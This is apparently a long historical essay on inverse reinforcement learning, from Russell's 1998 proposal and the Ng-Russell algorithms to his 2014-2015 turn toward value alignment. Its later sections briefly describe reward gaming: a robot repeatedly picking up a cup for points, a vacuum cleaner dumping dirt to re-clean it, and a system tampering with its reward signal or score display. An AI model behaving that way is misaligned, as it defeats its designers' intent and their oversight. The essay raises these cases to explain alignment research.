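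For sequences of decisions, Russell cited a 1978 paper in which the economist Thomas Sargent inferred a firm's hiring and firing costs from its employment record. If hiring and firing cost nothing, a rational firm would adjust its workforce as soon as wages changed. The more gradually it adjusts, the higher these costs must be.

Russell also cited *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality?*, a 1994 paper by John Rust, who later co-wrote the survey with Rawat. Rust's best-known study, from 1987, examined how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used the mileage at which Zurcher replaced engines to estimate how he weighed the money wasted by replacing an engine too early against the risk of a breakdown if he waited too long.

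Zurcher might replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage, perhaps because the first was making a strange noise that was not in the records. Rust treated such hidden reasons as random shocks to otherwise optimal decisions. He could then predict the probability of each choice, so one odd decision did not rule out a reward function. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that machine learning researchers later arrived at the same form of policy from a quite different starting point.

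Control engineers had an even older version of the problem. Rawat and Rust trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked which costs a given controller could be minimizing. Take a controller that keeps a ship on course. Each minute it removes a fraction $k$ of the remaining error, and it pays a cost of $q$ times the square of the error plus $r$ times the square of the correction. If the ship responds exactly to each correction, and the controller minimizes its total cost over all future time, then

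$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{k^2}{1-k}.$$

A controller that removes half the error each minute behaves as if error were penalized half as heavily as effort, and one that removes 90 percent behaves as if error were penalized about eight times as heavily as effort. The behavior reveals only the ratio of the two penalties, since doubling both would leave the behavior unchanged.

Russell did not cite Kalman. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody in computer science, control theory, psychology or biology had studied the problem in any generality. Kalman's result does not contradict this, because it covered only systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. But the basic idea of inferring an objective from behavior predated Russell's paper, and he did not suggest that it was new to economics.

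### What Russell added

Russell's contribution was to state the problem for agents in general and to present it to computer scientists as a computational one. He asked how efficiently an algorithm could solve it, how many observations it would need, how it would handle noise, and how to design experiments that narrow down the possible rewards. Removing the spider is an experiment of this kind. He also gave biologists a reason to care, since a model of animal learning with the wrong reward may fail even if its account of learning is right. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) also names models of human and animal behavior as the application he had in mind.

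Later researchers cite different original sources for the point that behavior does not determine a unique reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit the 1998 abstract, while Arora and Doshi credit Russell's 2000 paper with Andrew Ng. Russell raised uniqueness as an open question in the abstract, and he and Ng worked out the mathematics in the later paper.

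Biologists and statisticians eventually applied IRL to animals. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) uses it to infer the rules animals follow when they move in groups. In its model, an animal has a default way of moving and incurs a penalty for departing from it, so a large departure is evidence that the animal wanted to be somewhere else.

The story of how Russell came to the idea relies on recollections from much later. According to SuperSummary's *The Alignment Problem*, a study guide to Brian Christian's 2020 book, Russell wondered in the 1990s why people walk much the same way across cultures and periods. He suspected that imitation did not fully explain this and that walking optimizes something, but he could not say what. The 1998 paper cites studies of horses, which fits this account but does not confirm it.

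In the 1998 abstract, people appear alongside horses, bees and songbirds as something to explain. The abstract does not mention AI safety or propose that machines should learn human values in order to serve people. This is consistent with Russell's own memory. He told Quanta Magazine for *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that he connected IRL with the purpose of AI only after a stay in Paris in 2014.

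## The first algorithms and the problem of many answers, 2000

In 1998 Russell asked how efficiently a computer could solve inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and whether the answer would be unique. Two years later he and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, answered both questions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For small problems, a standard method finds a suitable reward function quickly. But the answer is never unique in the setting they studied, so they had to add their own preferences to choose one.

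### When is an observed policy the best one?

Suppose an observer knows every part of a Markov decision process (MDP) except the reward function, and knows what the agent does in every state. Ng and Russell began with rewards that depend only on the state, so for $n$ states the unknown reward function is a list of $n$ numbers, $R$. They labeled the agent's chosen action $a_1$ in every state, which loses no generality because the observer can number the actions differently in each state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition that $R$ must meet.

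They start with the value of the agent's policy. Let $P_{a_1}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that action $a_1$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$. The value of each state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average number of visits to state $j$ by an agent that starts in state $i$, with later visits discounted. Multiplying by $R$ adds up the rewards from all these visits.

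Now suppose the agent takes some other action $a$ once and then returns to its usual policy. It gets the same reward for the present state but may move to a different state next. The policy is optimal exactly when no such detour pays, wherever the agent starts. This means that $P_{a_1}V \geq P_aV$ for every other action $a$, and substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's theorem:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

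The inequality has to hold in every row, meaning in every state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $n(k-1)$ inequalities. All are linear in the unknown rewards, which makes the problem easy for a computer.

### A cat on a windowsill

Imagine a cat that spends every minute either on the floor (state A) or on a sunny windowsill (state B). Action $a_1$ takes the cat to the windowsill or keeps it there, and action $a_2$ does the same for the floor. The cat always chooses the windowsill. With a discount factor of 0.9, the matrices are

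$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The floor therefore has a value of $R(A) + 9R(B)$ and the windowsill a value of $10R(B)$. The cat's policy is optimal if the windowsill is worth at least as much as the floor, so the condition reduces to

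$$R(B) \geq R(A).$$

Any other discount factor gives the same result. A reward of 0 for the floor and 1 for the windowsill, written (0, 1), meets the condition. So do (0, 0), for a cat that cares about neither place, and (5, 5), for a cat that is equally happy in both. With the last two, every policy is optimal, so neither explains why the cat is on the windowsill.

We could exclude such ties by requiring $R(B) > R(A)$. According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the strict version of the theorem holds exactly when the observed policy is the only optimal one. That still leaves (0, 1), (0, 100) and (−3, −2), so the cat may like the windowsill a little, like it a lot, or dislike both places but the windowsill slightly less. Watching longer doesn't help, because we already know what the cat does in both states.

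Two of these ambiguities occur in every inverse reinforcement learning problem. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding the same number to all of them changes no decision. A constant reward function also fits any behavior.

For some policies, only constant reward functions fit. Suppose a second cat can go to the floor or the windowsill with certainty, but always chooses a wild leap that is equally likely to land it on either. If it preferred one place, it would go there, so only constant reward functions make its policy optimal. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) use a geometric argument to sort all finite IRL problems into three cases. They describe the first as having no solution except zero, though any constant would work. In the second, other reward functions fit, but each makes some alternative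 policy equally good. In the third, which includes the first cat, infinitely many reward functions make the observed policy strictly the best.

### Choosing one answer

Ng and Russell dealt with the surplus of answers by adding two preferences. They favored reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best action by a wide margin, and they favored small rewards, with zeros in most states. Komanduru and Honorio write the resulting problem as follows, with $P_a(i)$ standing for row $i$ of the matrix $P_a$:

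$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \neq a_1} \left[ (P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i))(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \right] - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |R_i|$$

The reward function must also satisfy the theorem, and every reward must lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Without this bound, scaling up all the rewards could widen the margin without limit. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently.

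For the cat, the margin is $R(B) - R(A)$ in both states, so the quantity to maximize is

$$2\,(R(B) - R(A)) - \lambda\,(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).$$

Let $R_{\max}$ be 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward function (0, 0) scores 0, (0, 1) scores 1 and (−1, 1) scores 2, which is the maximum. We would conclude that the cat dislikes the floor as much as it likes the windowsill, although nothing in its behavior suggests this. If we also require that rewards not be negative, the answer becomes (0, 1). With $\lambda = 3$, the penalty outweighs any margin and the answer is (0, 0). Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold for $\lambda$ above which the answer is zero. For the cat, the threshold is 2. They recommend setting $\lambda$ just below the threshold to get the simplest nonzero reward function.

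These preferences produce an answer but add no evidence about the agent. They are reasonable for tasks with a single goal, such as reaching a particular square on a board, but harder to defend for Russell's running horse, which may care about several things at once.

The penalty also affects the rewards for things the cat has never been able to reach. Suppose there is a garden outside, and the door has always been shut. The cat's behavior reveals nothing about how much it would like the garden, so the penalty sets the garden's reward to zero, as if the cat were indifferent to it. If someone opens the door, a prediction based on this reward function may be badly wrong.

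### Larger worlds and incomplete records

A car can have infinitely many combinations of position and speed, so nobody can list a reward for each one. Ng and Russell's second algorithm describes the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i \, \phi_i(s)$$

Each feature $\phi_i(s)$ is a number that the designer can calculate from the state, such as the distance to the next car. The observer only has to find the $d$ weights $\alpha_i$. The value of a policy is also a weighted sum, with the same weights, so the problem remains a linear program, but it now has infinitely many constraints, at least one for every state. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, explains that Ng and Russell checked the constraints only at a sample of states. They also penalized violations of optimality instead of forbidding them, since no combination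 of the chosen features might make the observed policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) later extended the theorem to continuous states, using infinite matrices.

The third algorithm is for an observer who has seen only some of the agent's journeys and does not know what it would do elsewhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the algorithm as a loop. The observer starts with a random policy and estimates the values of that policy and the expert's by averaging over many trials. A linear program finds weights that put the expert's value as far as possible above those of the other policies. The observer then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison, and repeats the loop.

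A driver might spend an average of 6 minutes of a trip in the right lane and have no collisions, while a random policy averages 3 minutes and 2 collisions. If weights must lie between −1 and 1, the driver's lead is largest with 1 point for each minute in the right lane and −1 for each collision, which gives the driver 6 points and the random policy 1. But reinforcement learning may then find a policy that spends 8 minutes in the right lane and has one collision, which scores 7. Since the driver is supposed to be the best, these weights must be wrong. The driver matches or beats both policies only if a collision loses at least as many points as 2 minutes in the right lane earn. Each new policy can reveal a mistake like this in the current estimate of what the driver wants.

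Every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which is slow. Parr calls the algorithm an important first step but not very practical or efficient.

### Three small experiments

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on simulated problems for which they had chosen the true reward function. The programmer Shaz-5 re-implemented the three tests in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, which gives the main settings.

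| Test | Setting | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 5 × 5 squares; the agent starts at the lower left and tries to move in one of four directions, with a 30 percent chance of a random move instead | Only in the upper-right square, where the journey ends |
| Mountain car | A car has to reach the top of a hill; the state consists of its position and speed | −1 for every step until it arrives |
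| Continuous grid | A square with sides of length 1; each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise | 1 in the upper-right corner area, 0 elsewhere |

In the grid world, the algorithm received the complete policy. The Gradient reproduces Ng and Russell's results for several values of $\lambda$, which show the estimated reward function becoming simpler as the penalty grew. In the mountain car test, the reward was a weighted sum of 26 smooth bumps spread over the car's possible positions. Since these features ignored speed, the algorithm could not have recovered a reward for driving fast. The continuous grid tested the third algorithm, which received only sampled trajectories. Shaz-5 repeated the experiments and recovered a close approximation to the true reward in the grid world and its general structure in the mountain car problem, and calls the solutions for the continuous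 grid reasonable.

Zhu and colleagues give more exact figures for the first algorithm on a larger grid of 16 × 16 squares, with a 10 percent chance of a random move. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones, where 1 means the two match except for scale and random rewards score about 0. The best policy for the recovered rewards agreed with the true policy in 94 percent of the squares. The other 6 percent must be ties or numerical errors, because the linear program accepts only rewards that make the observed policy optimal. The calculation took 1.65 seconds.

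These conditions were favorable because the expert behaved optimally and the true reward in the grid worlds was zero almost everywhere, as the penalty on large rewards assumes. The first algorithm also takes the transition probabilities as given. Komanduru and Honorio tested it with probabilities estimated from samples, on 30 random problems with five states and 30 with seven. It often returned a reward function for which the observed policy was not optimal under the true probabilities. Their own method, which requires a minimum margin in every state, succeeded almost every time once it had enough samples. The results probably differed because Ng and Russell's program maximizes the sum of the margins, so it can leave a margin of zero in some state, where a tiny error in the probabilities can change the best action.

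Inconsistent behavior causes a different failure. An animal that looks for food, then water, then food again does not follow one fixed policy, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the linear program is then likely to assign zero reward to every state. They suggest dividing the record into periods when the animal has a single goal and inferring a separate reward function for each.

### Rewards that differ without changing behavior

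Ng and Russell already knew something about the problem of many answers from earlier work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a machine learn faster. If a coffee robot gets no reward until it hands over a full cup, it may take a long time to earn anything, so its designer might add a point for picking up a cup. The robot could then learn to pick up the cup and put it down repeatedly to collect more points. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid such bugs.

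Their solution is to give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add the following reward when the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 1 when the robot holds the cup and 0 when it does not, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Picking up the cup earns 0.9, and putting it down earns −1. The second amount comes a minute later, so it counts as −0.9, and the round trip earns exactly nothing. The same cancellation happens on any path. When we add up the discounted extra rewards, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first:

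$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The extra rewards therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the best. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the rewards other than these additions and the familiar changes of scale can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

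This theorem gives a designer a safe way to add rewards, but it also means that an observer cannot tell from behavior whether such rewards have been added. If we start with the cat whose rewards are (0, 1) and set the potential to 0 for the floor and 10 for the windowsill, adding $F$ produces a second cat that gets 9 for jumping up, −9 for getting down, and nothing for sitting in either place. The second cat behaves exactly like the first, although it is rewarded for the jump and the first is rewarded for sitting in the sun.

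Russell's method of varying the conditions, which could separate a bee's fear of spiders from its dislike of flying, fails here. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, so the two cats would make the same choices however the house was rearranged, provided they discount the future in the same way. This should frustrate a biologist who wants to know why the cat sits on the windowsill, but it is harmless to someone building a machine to do what the cat does, since either reward function leads to the same actions everywhere.

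The garden behind the closed door is a bigger problem for that machine, because reward functions that agree while the door is shut may disagree once it opens. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all changes to the reward function that preserve the best policies in a given task, and uses it to explain why observing behavior in several tasks can remove some of the ambiguity. Stronger assumptions can also help. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010), Dvijotham and Todorov identified a class of decision problems in which the policy uniquely determines the costs.

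### From explaining behavior to learning a skill

By 2000 the study of animals and people no longer came first. Ng and Russell's abstract mentions it after apprenticeship learning, which means acquiring a skill by watching an expert. They still discussed animals, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) refer students to the paper's introduction for bees and songbirds. But they now also gave an engineering reason for wanting a reward function, arguing that it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient).

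The many answers matter less for the new purpose, because an engineer can be satisfied with any reward function that produces good work. A biologist needs the animal's actual reward function, and a wrong one is a failure even if it predicts the animal's every move. Ng, by then at Stanford, pursued the engineering approach with Pieter Abbeel in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They admit that although they can drive competently, they could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They add that in practice, engineers adjust rewards by hand until the machine does what they want.

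Abbeel and Ng's algorithm resembles the third one from 2000, but they no longer try to identify the true weights. They record the expert's feature expectations, which are the average discounted total of each feature over a journey. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, these totals determine how well a policy does. A machine whose totals are close to the expert's will therefore do almost as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm gets this close after a limited number of rounds and demonstrations.

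They tested it in a simulated car on a highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five, learning to crash as readily as to avoid crashing. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and 0.234 for the nasty one. Those signs fit the two styles, though the theory guarantees nothing about individual weights. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If pedestrians matter to the driver but are missing from the list, the machine can match every recorded total and still hit one. The designer no longer has to weigh the objectives but still has to list them all, and could leave one out, as King Midas did.

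By 2013 researchers had also relaxed the assumption that the expert never errs. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proposed a Bayesian version of IRL, which uses prior knowledge and the expert's actions to assign a probability to every possible reward function instead of selecting one. For the cat, (0, 1) and (0, 100) would both remain possible, with probabilities that depend partly on our prior beliefs. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) modeled noisy records of real driving by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose well. In the simplest form of their model, the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward. If one route is worth 5 and the only alternative 4, a driver takes the better one about 73 percent of the time, so a single bad turn no longer rules out a reward function. But the formula is an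 assumption about how people make mistakes, and other researchers later proved that behavior alone cannot show whether that assumption is right.

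## Russell's turn to the risks of advanced AI, 2013 to 2015

Several years before he posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded. For about sixteen years after 1998, he treated the two as separate subjects. We can date when he connected them fairly closely from his talks, essays and interviews from 2013 to 2015, although his later recollections do not quite agree.

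### An old question

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*. A young literary theorist in the novel asks a panel of leading figures what would follow if everyone agreed with them. This dismays the panelists, because they have been more concerned with winning the argument. Russell realized that he could ask the leading figures in AI much the same thing.

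The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Russell dates to 1994 in some places and 1995 in others, ends with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" It raises the possibility of good and bad outcomes and reaches no firm conclusion. Its tone is light. Russell and Norvig remark "Something to think about, anyway" after mentioning futurists who thought that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created a higher intelligence.

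In the late 1990s Russell organized a workshop, "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that most AI researchers had little interest in the long-term effects of major advances. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into AI, recorded this in its notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). The first IRL paper dates from about the same time as the workshop, so Russell had both the concern and the method by then, but he did not mention the concern in the paper.

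### Going public

By 2013, Russell writes in *Human Compatible*, he had become convinced that the consequences of superhuman AI were possibly the most important question facing humanity. He was then working partly in Paris, where he held the Chaire Blaise Pascal from 2012 to 2014. He first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, before an audience of mostly retired people. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: extinction, eternal life, faster-than-light travel, a visit from a superior alien civilization, and superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI because it could help with the others and because people have some say in how it arrives, which they would not have with an alien visit.

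Three months later he told GiveWell what research on the risks would need. He saw problems with two ways of giving a machine its objective. A designer could write down a utility function, but it might permit unacceptable decisions. The designer could instead train the machine with rewards, but would then have to define when to give a reward, which raises the same difficulty. Russell thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that makes paperclips until it has used up the world applied to both methods. He said child-rearing was the only available model for teaching an intelligent system to behave sensibly among people, and it was unclear whether its principles would work for machines.

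The notes do not mention IRL, although it is another way to give a machine an objective and Russell had named it himself. GiveWell's staff may have left it out, since the notes are a summary. But Russell also said that the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework, and he suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two on a retreat to create one. It seems unlikely that he would have said this if he already saw IRL as the framework.

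In April 2014 National Public Radio called Russell at a conference in Iceland to ask about *Transcendence*, a film in which activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. He had not seen it, so he went to a cinema in Boston on his way home to Paris, and shrank down in his seat as he watched. On April 19 the Huffington Post published an article about the film by Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It included his line from Dulwich about the biggest event in human history.

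In *Stephen Hawking*, a version of the article that The Independent published on May 1, the four men argue that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. They write that what matters in the short term is who controls AI, but in the long term it is "whether it can be controlled at all". They complain that little serious research addresses the question outside a few nonprofit institutes. One of the four institutes they name is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on its advisory board, according to a notice from the University of Cambridge (2014). The article made Russell's concern public, but it contains no technical proposal for AI researchers to pursue.

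### Agnus Dei on the Metro

Russell's best-known account of how he found an answer is set on the Paris Metro, where he used to learn his tenor part on the way to choir rehearsal. One day he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it occurred to him that what matters, and therefore the purpose of AI, is the overall quality of human experience, but a machine would not know what that was.

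Russell told this story to Quanta Magazine for its 2020 article, which dates the ride to 2014. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, based partly on a 2022 interview, places it on a winter evening in 2014. De Quetteville's interview for the Daily Telegraph, *Will AI rule the world?*, places it "nearly 10 years ago". That interview discusses *Human Compatible* and describes Nick Carter as head of the British armed forces, a post he left in 2021, so its wording would put the ride in 2012 or earlier. The year 2014 has better support, since two accounts give it and Russell was living in Paris that April. The Telegraph's "nearly 10 years" may be a loose estimate.

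The accounts also differ about how much he understood on the train. He told Quanta that he made the connection with IRL a few months later, when he talked to Bostrom at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry. "That was where the two things came together," he said. He reasoned that if machines were uncertain about what people want, they could use some kind of IRL to learn more. De Quetteville writes that he set the idea aside for later after the ride, which fits this delay. In the Pocketmags account, however, a key part of the Paris epiphany was realizing that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. Russell may have compressed several months of thinking into one evening when he told the story in 2022.

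Russell's writings from the time support the slower version. On November 14, 2014, the online forum Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared fears of an AI takeover to a religion. In his reply, *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", but he did not mention IRL or say how a machine might learn those values. Edge's 500-word limit on comments could explain the omission. By January 2015 he was presenting IRL as a route to alignment, so he probably made the connection in 2014, as he remembers.

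In the reply, Russell also held that nobody needs to prove that AI will end the world, as CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports. A convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal is enough. That is a reasonable basis for funding some research, much as a small chance of fire is a reason to insure a house. But Russell also wanted to change the goals of the whole field, a much larger undertaking, and for that he relied on a second argument, that even household robots will need to share many human values.

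### Puerto Rico and the research agenda

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI for AI researchers and others. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Russell drafted the letter and signed it first, according to Quanta Magazine. The entrepreneur Elon Musk also signed it, and he contributed money for the grants program that funded Russell's project on value alignment.

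The letter was based on a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) developed into the article *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the time the article appeared, nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter. The agenda was broad enough to attract people who disagreed about superintelligence, and much of it concerned unemployment, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and computer security.

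Its most relevant part for Russell's later program explains why proofs about AI systems are not enough. A theorem about the design of an agent has the form

$$\text{if the environment satisfies } \phi, \text{ then the agent's behavior satisfies } \psi.$$

The agent can still do harm if the assumption $\phi$ is false in the real world or the requirement $\psi$ is wrong. Russell and colleagues take an example from the 2010 edition of his textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its dirt container, the best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. This satisfies the requirement perfectly, and a proof cannot reveal the mistake because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

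Rewarding a clean floor instead fixes the vacuum cleaner's behavior. Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write the requirement for a machine that acts in many areas of life. Even translating the law literally into a utility function was far beyond the technology of 2015. It would also work badly, since legislators expect human judges to apply laws flexibly and with background values that a machine may lack. Rewarding good behavior is also risky, because a capable system may find ways to control the reward signal directly.

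The document then introduces IRL, which "may offer a viable approach" to acquiring values, but adds that other methods could make different assumptions about how people think, or imitate the way people acquire ethical values. The document had to represent a large group, and it presents IRL as one promising approach among many.

### What Russell proposed on his slides

Russell went further in his undated slides for the Puerto Rico meeting, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. After setting out the problem, he announces a proposal for "Provably* beneficial* AI" and then asks, "Yes, but how?" The asterisks mark both words as needing qualification.

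Russell considers some answers that do not involve learning human values. One is to have a superintelligent verifier check the design of a superintelligent agent before anyone switches the agent on. But he asks whether checking an agent is any easier than making decisions as well as the agent does. When he discussed a similar idea with GiveWell eleven months earlier, the doubt was whether anybody could specify what the verifier should check for. IRL offers a way around the specification problem, because a machine might learn what people want even if they cannot write it down. The theorem would then be about how well the machine learns.

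The slides refer to such theorems as "probably approximately aligned learning". The phrase adapts "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning. Russell does not state a theorem, but by analogy it would say that

$$\Pr\left[\, V_{\pi^*} - V_{\pi} \leq \varepsilon \,\right] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Here $V_{\pi^*}$ is the value to people of the best policy, and $V_\pi$ is the value to them of the policy the machine has learned. The machine is "approximately" aligned if the difference is at most $\varepsilon$, and "probably" so if this holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. If the best coffee routine is worth 5.9, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.01, a robot that has watched its owner for long enough has at least a 99 percent chance of finding a routine worth 5.4 or more.

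Abbeel and Ng had proved something close to this in 2004 for machines that learn from an expert. But the theorem doesn't cover the remaining 1 percent of cases, when the robot might burn down the kitchen. A manufacturer might accept that risk in a coffee machine, but hardly in a system with power over everyone. Russell and colleagues also warn that existing bounds of this type mostly apply to unrealistic settings, and even there require too many observations to be practical.

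The next item is a one-line sketch of cooperative IRL: "Learn a multiagent reward function whose Nash equilibria optimize the payoff for humans". In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own behavior. Suppose an owner sets out a mug or a teacup while a robot in the next room makes coffee or tea. Coffee in the mug is worth 10 to the owner, tea in the teacup is worth 6, and a mismatch is worth nothing. If the robot's reward equals the owner's payoff, both matches are equilibria, because either party would cause a mismatch by switching alone. They could therefore stay with tea indefinitely, even though coffee is worth more to the owner.

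Now suppose the robot receives 1 for making coffee and 0 for making tea. It will make coffee whatever the owner does, so the owner will set out the mug, and the only equilibrium is the one the owner likes best. A machine's best reward function may therefore differ from the owner's, but choosing it requires knowing what the owner prefers. The sketch does not explain how the machine would learn those preferences while interacting with the owner. The 2016 model of cooperative IRL instead gave the person and the machine the same reward function.

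Russell also wanted the machine to begin with a "broad Bayesian prior" over human payoffs, meaning that it should treat many possible human values as plausible before it has seen any evidence. He wanted it to be risk-averse as well. Suppose a robot is tidying up and finds a box of old letters. It estimates a 95 percent chance that the owner would be glad to be rid of them, a gain of 1, and a 5 percent chance that the owner treasures them, a loss of 10. Throwing them out is worth 0.45 on average. If the robot is risk-averse and counts losses double, the figure falls to −0.05 and it leaves the box alone. Asking is better still. If a question counts as a loss of 0.1, the robot can expect 0.85, since it will discard the letters only with permission.

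A robot with a narrow prior might assign zero probability to letters having sentimental value. It would then expect a certain gain of 1 and have no reason to ask. Risk aversion would not help, because the robot would see no risk. If instead the prior is broad enough and the robot cautious enough, it will do nothing useful, because almost any action might be a disaster for someone.

### The argument in full

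Russell set out his reasoning most completely in his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015. He wrote that AI researchers work on maximizing the expected value of a utility function and treat the function as somebody else's responsibility. If the result is bad, they can say that the decisions were excellent and the utility function was wrong. Russell pointed out that nobody would accept this excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

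It follows that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". Russell also warned in his grant proposal that if the objective is wrong, an improvement in decision-making can make matters worse. The machine therefore has to learn the right objective. Russell thought it could, because people leave so much evidence of what they value, both in what they do and in nearly everything they have written or filmed. In his spring 2015 interview with Quanta, he mentioned records of "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

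These records include people's statements about their own behavior, which the IRL algorithms of 2000 could not use. An algorithm that sees only that a man smokes every day will conclude that he wants cigarettes. If he also writes that he wishes he could stop, a reader learns that his habit conflicts with that wish. Russell compared this with customary international law, which courts infer from what states usually do out of a sense of obligation, not from mere habit. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the technical problem larger, because a machine would need a theory of how people's statements relate to their values, including when they are boasting, being polite or deceiving themselves.

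Russell conceded that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and that values vary from place to place. He did not know how much harm a small error in the learned values might do as machines became more capable. He said so again in the Quanta interview, and his slides listed the question as a problem for analysis. He suggested that machines could err on the side of doing nothing when people's values conflict, but added that this might be difficult.

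Russell still gave several reasons for optimism. Data was abundant, machines could share what they learned about the values people have in common, and companies would have a strong incentive to solve the problem, since nobody would buy a domestic robot with bad judgment. Broad priors and caution should also lead a machine to consult people at length and study their literature and history before it did anything serious.

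His weakest reason was that learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. A scientist can test a theory of falling objects by dropping something, but an observer with a wrong theory of someone's values may never discover the error, because different combinations of values and mistakes can produce the same behavior. Someone who always loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. An observer cannot tell which by watching more games without already knowing something about how people play.

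### What "provably" could mean

Russell told Quanta that "provably aligned" was a deliberately provocative phrase because it combines proof with human values, which may always be somewhat mysterious. He hoped to prove that a machine would understand most of what people's behavior reveals. Some details might be missing or in dispute, but if the machine had the basics right, he thought it should be possible to show that it could not do much harm. This is a weaker guarantee than the phrase suggests. It also depends on the effect of small errors in the machine's understanding, which Russell had just said he did not understand.

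He also had in mind a separate kind of proof, about whether a machine could change its objective. He used the example of DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It would be relatively easy to prove that DQN never stops trying to raise its score, because it can act only inside the game. It is harder to prove that a robot with an arm won't reach over and alter the device that displays the score. Russell pointed to work on air traffic control as an example of theorems about physical objects. Engineers assume very conservative limits on how aircraft can move and prove that no two will collide. The proof applies to real aircraft as long as they stay within those limits.

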